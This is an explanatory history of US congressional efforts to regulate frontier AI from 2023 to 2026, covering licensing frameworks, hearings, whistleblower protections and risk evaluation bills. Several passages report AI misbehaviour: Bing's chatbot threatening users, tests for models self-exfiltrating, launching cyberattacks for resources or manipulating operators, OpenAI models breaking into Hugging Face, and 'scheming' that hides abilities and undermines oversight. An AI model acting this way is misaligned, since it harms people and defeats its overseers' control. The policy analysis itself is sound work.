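Readers of his appeal suggested other reasons. One, who worked in government relations, said press coverage linking AI safety groups to wealthy donors might have made those donors wary of federal politics. Another suspected that funders with investments in AI companies would avoid a group that might slow those companies down, but was not sure this explained the Center's case. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported the Center, which counts somewhat against that theory.

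The former employee at first blamed a general dislike of advocacy but, after talking to people who knew the funders, came to think that the Center's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. The former employee still believed that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups, and estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. The Center's status as a 501(c)(4) also made fundraising harder, because many foundations cannot give to such groups.

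These explanations are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without the funders' own account. The admission of internal mistakes deserves particular weight because the person who made it wanted readers to give more money to groups like the Center.

The appeal failed, and Kraus announced that the Center was closing for lack of funding, although new donors might still revive it. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* also reported the closure. In the Center's last normal week, one employee finished an estimate of what the model bill would cost the government and industry. A paper on whistleblowers followed in June 2025. The former employee collected the Center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

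### After the Center closed

By the summer of 2026, others were writing bills. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The framework would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and replace state laws with a federal standard, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Having a prepared text helps any group, and OpenAI could also afford to keep its lobbyists.

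Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, at about the same time. It would put the renamed institute in charge of auditing and verification (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). Legislation that ArcaMax described that month would require large developers to hire licensed private organizations to check their compliance twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. This is close to the audit system in the Center's 2025 bill, but the Center did not invent private auditing, and the similarity does not prove that anyone copied its bill. In July, the Future of Life Institute offered state legislatures a model bill on joint and several liability, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026).

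The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the closest event yet to the warning shot Green-Lowe had described. Soon afterward, more than a year after the Center closed, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill, which partly overlaps with the emergency powers in the Center's model bill.

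## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposal on extreme risks

On 16 April 2024, a week after the Center for AI Policy launched its model bill, four senators also proposed licences for frontier AI. Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island and independent Angus King of Maine sent the Senate's AI working group a letter and a two-page framework. The Center had a full bill but no sponsor, while the senators could introduce a bill themselves and did so in December.

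Senator Angus King's announcement, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), describes the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal exclusively with extreme risks from advanced AI. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed licensing in 2023, but as part of a broader framework. In their letter, the four senators mention disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but leave these to other proposals. They focus on the danger that terrorists, hostile states or less sophisticated attackers might use AI to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.

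The senators rely heavily on national security officials for evidence. They cite warnings from the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and the director of the FBI. They quote Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who told a Senate committee that a small group working in secret with powerful AI might develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They also describe a study in which a language model gave instructions for building a dirty bomb. They admit that a determined person can already find much of this information online, but argue that the danger grows when one tool collects it for people without expertise. The risk then depends on how much help a model adds, which the later bill was meant to measure.

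Two of the four had long experience of defence policy. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and King co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, an advisory body on cyber defence whose recommendations had become law in dozens of cases. Romney had told a Senate hearing the previous September that he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful, according to KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence*.

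### Which models the framework covered, and what developers would do

The full text appears in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies, and it wrongly labels the framework as enacted. A model had to meet two conditions to come under the rules:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. It was either a broadly capable, general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

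The computing threshold was the same as in President Biden's executive order. The senators said the rules would apply only to models that nobody had yet developed, so no company would have had to withdraw a product. But because a model had to meet both conditions, a specialized biology model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have been exempt, however dangerous it was.

The first duties would apply to companies that sold or rented out very large amounts of computing power for AI. They would have to report big purchases or big users to the oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.

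Developers would have to notify the oversight body before they started training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from leaks and theft. They might also have to report on these steps. Unlike the Center's bill, the proposal would not require them to get permission before training.

The company would need a licence to release the model. The evaluation would consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so the oversight body could not refuse a licence because the model was biased or likely to put people out of work. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be licensed for open release and a riskier one only for vetted customers or limited public use. The senators did not say what level of risk would be too high or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

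### The choice of an oversight body

The senators suggested four options for the oversight body. They gave reasons for each but mostly left out the drawbacks, which are fairly easy to identify.

An interagency body could resemble the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for threats to national security. It could draw on experts in weapons, disease and computer security wherever they already worked. But the departments would have to agree, and it might be hard to hold any one of them responsible for a bad decision.

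The Commerce Department already contained NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. However, NIST's standards are usually voluntary, and Commerce also exists to promote American business. The Energy Department had supercomputers, the national laboratories and long experience handling nuclear secrets, but it had dealt much less with companies that sell software to the public.

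A new agency would suit risks that cross departmental boundaries, but it would need buildings, staff and a head before it could review anything. Libertarians were already attacking the Center for proposing one. Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted it to employ AI engineers and weapons specialists and to report to Congress on new risks.

The senators left the choice open, which avoided an early argument over committee jurisdiction but gave no committee chair a particular reason to take up the proposal.

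### The replies

The senators asked the public and interested groups to email comments to Romney's office by 17 May, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. Outside groups could therefore contribute without a meeting or an invitation. But the working group released its roadmap, which the senators' letter was meant to influence, on 15 May, two days before the deadline. The comments came too late to affect the roadmap, though they could still influence the four senators' bill.

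The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose chief executive had spoken at the eighth forum, sent five pages on the last day. *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praises the framework as an early attempt to deal directly with extreme risks. MIRI mainly asks the senators to cover loss of control as well as misuse. It argues that as AI systems approach and then exceed human abilities, they might cause a catastrophe even when everyone using them means well.

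The submission begins with a mild example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, which Microsoft had neither intended nor predicted. MIRI argues that similar failures would be much more serious in a system that could act by itself, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to test for such failures. These included a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, copying itself out of the company's computers, or manipulating the people operating it. This was probably the most persuasive point for a senator's office, because MIRI could describe its request as making companies do what two of them had already promised.

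MIRI also wanted developers to test models during training, and not only before release. Terrorists need access to a model to misuse it, but a model that misbehaves on its own might do so before the developer releases it. The framework's licence would come too late to prevent that. Security rules would also have to change, since companies would need to prevent the model from escaping as well as being stolen.

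The institute admitted that these tests would be difficult. To test for misuse, experts choose a dangerous task, such as finding a flaw in software, and see whether a non-expert can do it with the model's help. To test for autonomy, they have to find out everything the model can do, and nobody had a reliable way to tell when they had succeeded. MIRI thought this was a reason to do the research sooner. A sceptical staffer could have replied that Congress should not require a test before anyone knows how to do it.

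Three of the other suggestions would have strengthened the framework even if it dealt only with misuse. First, MIRI asked for outside audits, so that companies would not be "grading their own homework". Second, it warned that anyone who can download a model can cheaply remove its safety training, so the government should judge an open model as if it had none. Third, it wanted the regulator to be able to change the computing threshold quickly. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, 32 months after the framework came out, a developer could match the abilities of a model at the 10²⁶ threshold with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth as many.

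Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, opposed licensing. He told reporters in June 2024 that the government should instead hold developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. He also defended open models, on much the same grounds as Martin Casado at the eighth forum (Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024)). IBM had a commercial interest in open models because it had built its strategy around open source. But liability has the advantage that officials don't need to guess in advance which models are dangerous.

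The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), written for a Commerce Department inquiry into open models, takes a similar position. It raises the free speech objection that was also made to the Center's bill, and argues that punishing concrete misuse is more effective and adaptable than restricting the technology.

Both arguments apply much better to ordinary harm than to the four risks in the framework. A court can make a company pay for a defective product, but no company could pay for an epidemic, and a lawsuit is unlikely to deter a terrorist. In the same Roll Call article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, argues that if Congress waits for concrete harm from frontier systems, its rules will almost certainly come too late.

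Some people who wanted rules for frontier AI criticized the framework for a different reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. The framework's duties applied to any model above a threshold, and a developer might avoid them by training more efficiently. A law that covered the company could also address what happened inside it before release, which might have met part of MIRI's concern.

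Romney told Roll Call that the proposal was unlikely to pass in 2024 "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

### From two pages to a bill

On 19 December 2024, Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) with the other three senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The title put competition with other countries first. Moran said the sponsors had received feedback from across the technology industry, government and elsewhere, according to Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

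The sponsors had chosen the Commerce Department, where the bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. A new under secretary with national security experience, confirmed by the Senate, would lead it. The bill kept part of the interagency option, since the office would coordinate with eight other agencies and each would have to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would help it compete for engineers.

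The proposal no longer included a licence. Within a year, the office would design a test for frontier models that developers would run themselves, which the sponsors called a "take-home test". To design the test, the office would first estimate the baseline risk, meaning how capable a person would be of creating a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model. Developers would then test for ways the model increased that risk.

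Suppose a company wants to sell access to a finished model. It runs the test, sends in the results and notifies the office. The under secretary may then review the model, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish. If the safeguards are inadequate, the under secretary can prohibit the release but must explain why. The company can fix the problem and ask for another 90-day review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days. A company that went through all three steps might wait about nine months.

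The sponsors said the bill would ensure a "presumption of approval". The bill does not contain that phrase but has much the same effect, since a company would need no licence and the government would have to act to stop a release. However, while the bill forbids a company to release a model that the under secretary has prohibited, it does not expressly require the company to wait during a review. The office could probably have required this in its regulations. Without such a rule, a company could have released a model for download on the second day of the review, making a prohibition on the ninetieth day useless.

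Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*.

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
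| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or intended for a listed dangerous field | Nearly the same, but only if people in the United States can use the model |
| Changes to the threshold | Regular re-evaluation | Commerce recommends changes to Congress at least every two years |
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use, and vet customers | The largest data centres report their owner and location; chip sellers and cloud providers vet foreign customers |
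| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No notice; developer follows standards for testing and security |
| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | Developer's own test, then a possible 90-day review and a power to prohibit release |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None stated | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to ten years in prison |
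| Money | None stated | Authorizes $50 million |

Most of these changes made the proposal easier for companies to accept. The bill also dropped the tiers, which may have been a mistake. Under the framework, a model that was safe on a company's own servers but dangerous to release for download could have received a limited licence. The bill gave the under secretary power to prohibit a release but no express power to attach conditions.

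The rule on data centres was fairly well matched to the computing threshold. It covered sites with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a site would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Real training runs are less efficient, but the government would at least have known where someone could train a frontier model quickly.

The Center for AI Policy, which had asked for much more, endorsed the bill the next day. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the center said the bill would add a great deal of security with little or no harm to innovation. It said the bill had come too late to pass in that Congress but called it a blueprint for 2025.

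### Whether the bill left out misalignment

The bill's text mostly shows that its sponsors had not accepted MIRI's main request. Supporters described the bill's scope in different ways. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it would safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment", which would have met MIRI's request.

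The findings at the start of the bill cover terrorists, hostile states and other "bad actors", but not systems that act against their developers' wishes. The baseline for the test is what a person could do without the model, which makes little sense for a model acting by itself. Most importantly, one clause bars the under secretary from requiring tests for any risk other than the five listed. The office could not have made a developer check whether a model deceived its operators or resisted shutdown, unless the behaviour was connected to a weapon or a cyberattack.

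Some provisions of the bill support MacKenzie's view. Its definition of red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail, includes looking for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" related to the five risks. A model that broke into other computers on its own would surely pose a cyber risk, so an ambitious under secretary might have written standards for that. The security rules for model weights might have made it harder for a model to copy itself. The office would also have had to study new and unforeseen risks every two years and report to Congress.

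These provisions would have covered loss of control only where it overlapped with the listed dangers. The development standards might have applied to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because it was a cyberattack. But the under secretary would have had no power to prohibit anything, because the models were still in testing and the bill's review began only when a company wanted to release a model outside its own custody.

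The sponsors had reasons to keep the bill narrow. Officials had testified about weapons, and senators from both parties could agree about the threat from terrorists. MIRI had also said that tests for autonomy needed a lot more research. That would have justified delaying such tests, but the bill prohibited the office from requiring them until Congress changed the law. The bill also left changes to the computing threshold to Congress, although MIRI had asked for a regulator that could act quickly. The developer's test did not meet MIRI's request for mandatory outside audits either.

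### After Romney left

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee 15 days before the 118th Congress ended. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), lists no further action. The bill lapsed in January 2025. Romney, its lead sponsor, had not run for re-election and left the Senate that month. He had said he hoped the bill would be a starting point for Congress and the incoming administration.

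His retirement does not fully explain why no one appears to have reintroduced the bill under its old title, because the other four sponsors stayed in the Senate. Moran was in the new majority and on the relevant committee, according to the member list in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025). But the new President had cancelled the executive order from which the bill took its computing threshold, and a Republican who revived the bill would have been asking him to create a new regulatory office.

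Parts of the proposal came back in other bills. In September 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would put an evaluation programme for advanced AI in the Energy Department, one of the four options in the framework. A year later, he and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

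The House's Frontier Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, is the closest successor in structure. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license independent organizations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This goes further than the 2024 bill, which would have let the government stop only a release. The similar job title is weak evidence of borrowing from the 2024 bill, since other under secretaries already run parts of the department.

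In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 2024 bill would have allowed 90 days for review and let the government prohibit a model's release.

By September 2026, Senate leaders were again discussing a power of that kind. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The government might also be able to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*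 (2026)). Unlike the Romney bill, the draft would also override some state AI laws. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules, and the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee when it received Romney's bill, published her own framework. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, its list of catastrophic risks includes loss of human control and AI agents that escape from secure tests, and it calls for independent audits before release. MIRI had asked Romney's office for much the same in May 2024. Cantwell could become chair again if Democrats win the Senate in November.

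## The Judiciary subcommittee hearings and company insiders

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for AI developers in September 2023, seven months before Romney and his three colleagues did. They arrived at the idea through public hearings. As chair and ranking member of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology, they could question witnesses on the record, which nobody could do at Schumer's closed forums. In 2023 they heard mostly from company executives and academics, and in September 2024 they turned to people who had left the companies.

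### The hearings of 2023

Blumenthal opened the first hearing, on 16 May 2023, with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told the senators that if AI went wrong, it could go quite wrong. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. The Center for AI Policy asked for much the same in 2024, and could accurately tell staffers that Altman had already proposed it.

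Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, wanted a safety review before release, like the one for new medicines. Blumenthal quoted Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, which was still much vaguer than the remark Blumenthal had quoted.

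The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of the next AI hearing, held on 25 July 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most specific warning. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said that some of the necessary steps required knowledge people could not find with a search engine, and that current models could fill in a few of these steps, but unreliably. He thought there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require testing and audits of new models, and fund research on how to measure what models can do.

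Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell presented early versions of the arguments they later made at the eighth forum. Bengio said human-level AI might arrive within two decades or even a few years, far sooner than he had once believed. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described "bipartisan unanimity" on regulating AI, but at that stage the senators had agreed only that there should be rules.

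### A framework on one page

The two senators announced their framework on 8 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. It had five parts.

1. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The body could audit companies, and its staff would follow strict rules on conflicts of interest.
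2. The oversight body and private citizens could take AI companies to court over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, the law that protects internet platforms from liability for what their users post, did not cover AI.
3. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
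4. Developers would disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limits and safety. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and the public could look up harmful incidents in a database.
5. Consumers would have more control over their personal data, and companies would face strict limits on AI products for children.

Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* warned clients that the right to sue could lead to many lawsuits. The senators did not define a "sophisticated" model, set a computing threshold or decide whether an existing agency could do the licensing.

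Four days later, the senators presented their framework at another hearing. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licences for the most powerful models. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, worried that Congress would settle for half-measures such as transparency and ethical principles, which would not stop companies from doing harmful things openly. *US Senate Judiciary Hearing on Oversight of A.I* (Miller, 2023) contains the transcript. Microsoft's support was useful to Blumenthal and Hawley, although critics of licensing could reply that a company of its size could easily get a licence.

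### The right to warn

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage.

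On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They wrote that the companies knew a great deal about the dangers of their systems but had little obligation to tell the government, and that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from disclosing those dangers themselves. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because these protect people who report illegal conduct and most of what the signatories feared was legal.

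The signatories addressed all four of their requests to the companies. They asked companies to support open criticism and not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way for employees to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organization. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This last request was the most ambitious because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

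The letter contained no requests to Congress, but it was useful to legislators because it described a specific gap in the law. A senator could close that gap without defining AGI or creating an agency.

### Senators write to OpenAI

That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. Senators then began sending letters.

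Brian Schatz and four colleagues, including Mark Warner and Angus King, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety research, whether it would enforce its non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. On 1 August, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had long championed whistleblowers, asked about the company's confidentiality, severance and non-disparagement agreements. Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent questions a week later.

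OpenAI answered the five senators on 31 July. It said it had removed the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, except where both sides had agreed to them, and had opened a hotline for concerns. Altman announced that the company was working with the AI Safety Institute to give it early access to the next model. He also repeated the promise to commit 20% of OpenAI's computing power to safety, but now for work across the whole company. In 2023, OpenAI had promised that computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and it had since disbanded the team. Many things count as safety work in a company that size, so the new promise was easier to keep and harder for senators to check.

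The letters took the senators almost no effort and led to written commitments within days. However, OpenAI chose what to commit to, and it was already under pressure from the press and former staff.

### The insiders' hearing

On 17 September 2024, the subcommittee held a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, none of whom still worked at the companies they described. The day before, OpenAI had announced that Altman would leave its safety committee, which would become an independent board committee. OpenAI did not say that the hearing had prompted the change, though the timing was convenient.

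Helen Toner had sat on OpenAI's board and voted to remove Altman in November 2023. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) concentrates on AGI, the subject where she saw the widest gap between what people said inside the companies and what the public heard. Outsiders tended to dismiss AGI as marketing or science fiction. She told the senators that many people inside the leading companies treated it as a serious goal that they might reach within years, and that some of them thought it could lead to human extinction. Her evidence was her own experience of those conversations and of a board that had tried to restrain a company with a lot of money at stake.

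Toner asked Congress to require transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, fund research on testing and safety, help build a profession of outside auditors, protect whistleblowers, hire more technical experts and clarify who is liable for harm. She argued that Congress could adopt these measures while experts still disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. That made her list easier to defend than the Center's bill. But she did not ask for a licensing agency, and none of her measures would by itself let the government stop a dangerous release.

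William Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and had signed the right-to-warn letter. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), he says that OpenAI might build AGI in as little as three years and that nobody knows how to make it safe. He also points out that OpenAI's o1 model, released five days before the hearing, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left the company by then, so he based this claim on its published tests.

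Saunders's most important testimony was that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. "Security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI," he told the senators, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024). Only an employee could have known this, and investigators could test the claim, unlike a forecast about AGI. Saunders wanted independent experts to test systems before and after release, and he wanted a clear place in government where employees could report dangers without fear of retaliation.

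Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her in 2021. She described an industry that rewarded people for launching products and gave them little reason to work out beforehand who might be harmed. She wanted companies to document their data and models, test how well their systems worked for different groups, and protect employees who spoke up. Her concerns were mainly about present harm, but they overlapped with Saunders's on testing and whistleblowers more than the usual division between "ethics" and "safety" would suggest.

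David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI and election integrity at Meta, told the senators that voluntary self-regulation was a myth. He argued that a company's safety team could lose its staff and influence whenever managers changed their priorities. He wanted Congress to enact the Blumenthal and Hawley framework, with labels to help people trace AI-made content. He also said it was not too late to act, and the other witnesses agreed, according to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account.

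The senators were friendly. Hawley said the executives who had testified earlier had an enormous financial interest in the subject, and that these witnesses could speak more freely. Blumenthal asked about the usual objection that rules would help China overtake the United States. Toner replied that China regulated its own AI companies heavily and was struggling to keep up for other reasons.

The exchanges about whistleblowers were the most practical because they raised small, concrete problems that senators could solve without agreeing about extinction. Luskin (2024) devoted most of *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* to them. Saunders explained that employees might see something very dangerous that broke no law. Mitchell explained that a worried employee often does not know whom to contact or what counts as whistleblowing.

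Nobody from OpenAI testified to confirm or dispute Saunders's account, and friendly senators did not question it very closely. The witnesses had also fallen out with their employers or lost faith in them, so they were not a fair sample of opinion inside the companies, and their concrete claims deserve more weight than their general impressions.

### Why the framework did not become a bill

The subcommittee's hearings put specific statements on the public record, where journalists and later investigators could use them. Executives had to answer questions in public, and lying to Congress is a crime. The hearings also showed senators which proposals had support from both parties. But a hearing does not oblige a company to change anything, and it leaves the hard choices in a bill for later.

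Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal had told a Connecticut news site he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. No comprehensive bill appeared in 2023 or 2024. Neither senator fully explained why in public, so the reasons are partly guesswork, but the main one was probably jurisdiction. Judiciary dealt with liability, while a new licensing body for technology companies would most likely have fallen under the Commerce Committee, which neither man led.

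One part of the framework had already met this obstacle. In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a two-page bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. The senators had little hope of getting a licensing agency past Cruz when he had blocked even a short bill on liability.

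The majority leader was also running his own process, a series of forums followed by a roadmap. Until the roadmap came out, other senators had a good reason to wait before cosponsoring someone else's comprehensive bill. By the time the insiders testified, the election was seven weeks away.

Blumenthal and Hawley's later experience supports the explanation about committees. In 2025, they introduced a bill to ban AI companion chatbots for minors, with criminal penalties, which went to the Judiciary Committee. The committee approved it 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the markup. The comparison is imperfect, because few senators want to vote against grieving parents, but it at least shows that the two senators could get a bill through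 their own committee.

### The whistleblower bill

The insiders' most direct result was the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Grassley, by then chair of the full Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025, eight months after the hearing, with three Democrats and two other Republicans, including Schatz and Hawley. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cited his 2024 letter to Altman.

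The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid an employer to fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish someone for reporting an AI security weakness or an "AI violation". A violation includes breaking federal law or failing to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part would close the gap that the right-to-warn signatories had described, since the danger would not have to be illegal. The bill would also protect former employees and contractors.

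If an engineer found that a model could help make a pathogen, told her manager, and lost her job after taking the matter to a Senate committee, the bill would let her complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary did not decide within 180 days, the engineer could go to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay, and compensation that included her legal costs. The company could not use a contract or a compulsory arbitration clause to take these rights away.

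The bill is narrower than the letter because it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. The signatories wanted to be able to go public after every other channel had failed, but the bill would not clearly protect an employee who did so. Kokotajlo's case also does not fit the bill neatly, because he risked his shares by refusing to sign an agreement, before reporting anything to the government. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to expand the current proposals, partly because retaliation is hard to prove. The bill's definition of an employer, however, is very broad and covers almost any business, not only frontier developers.

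The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions because it deals with employment. Grassley chaired a powerful committee, but not that one, so he could not schedule a markup of his own bill. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, he welcomed a letter from 22 groups to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the committee that had the bill. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a tracking page updated in June 2026, lists no action after the referral.

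In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Grassley's was probably one of them. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described the bill as pending on 5 November.

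### The risk evaluation bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025. The bill keeps little of their 2023 framework except the idea that the government should examine powerful models before companies release them.

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. Deploying a model without complying would be illegal, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

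Unlike the Romney bill, this one explicitly covers loss of control. The dangers to be tested in the U.S. Senate's official text include "scheming behavior", meaning an AI system's attempts to deceive its operators by hiding its abilities or undermining their oversight. But the bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system "deviates from rules" its operators have set, which ordinary chatbots do every day.

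The main weakness is that a developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, which could still release the model. Adding the Romney bill's power to prohibit a release would have brought the proposal closer to what MIRI had requested.

Hawley and Blumenthal presented the programme as a way to collect evidence for a permanent law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would recommend to Congress a system of federal oversight, possibly including licences. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

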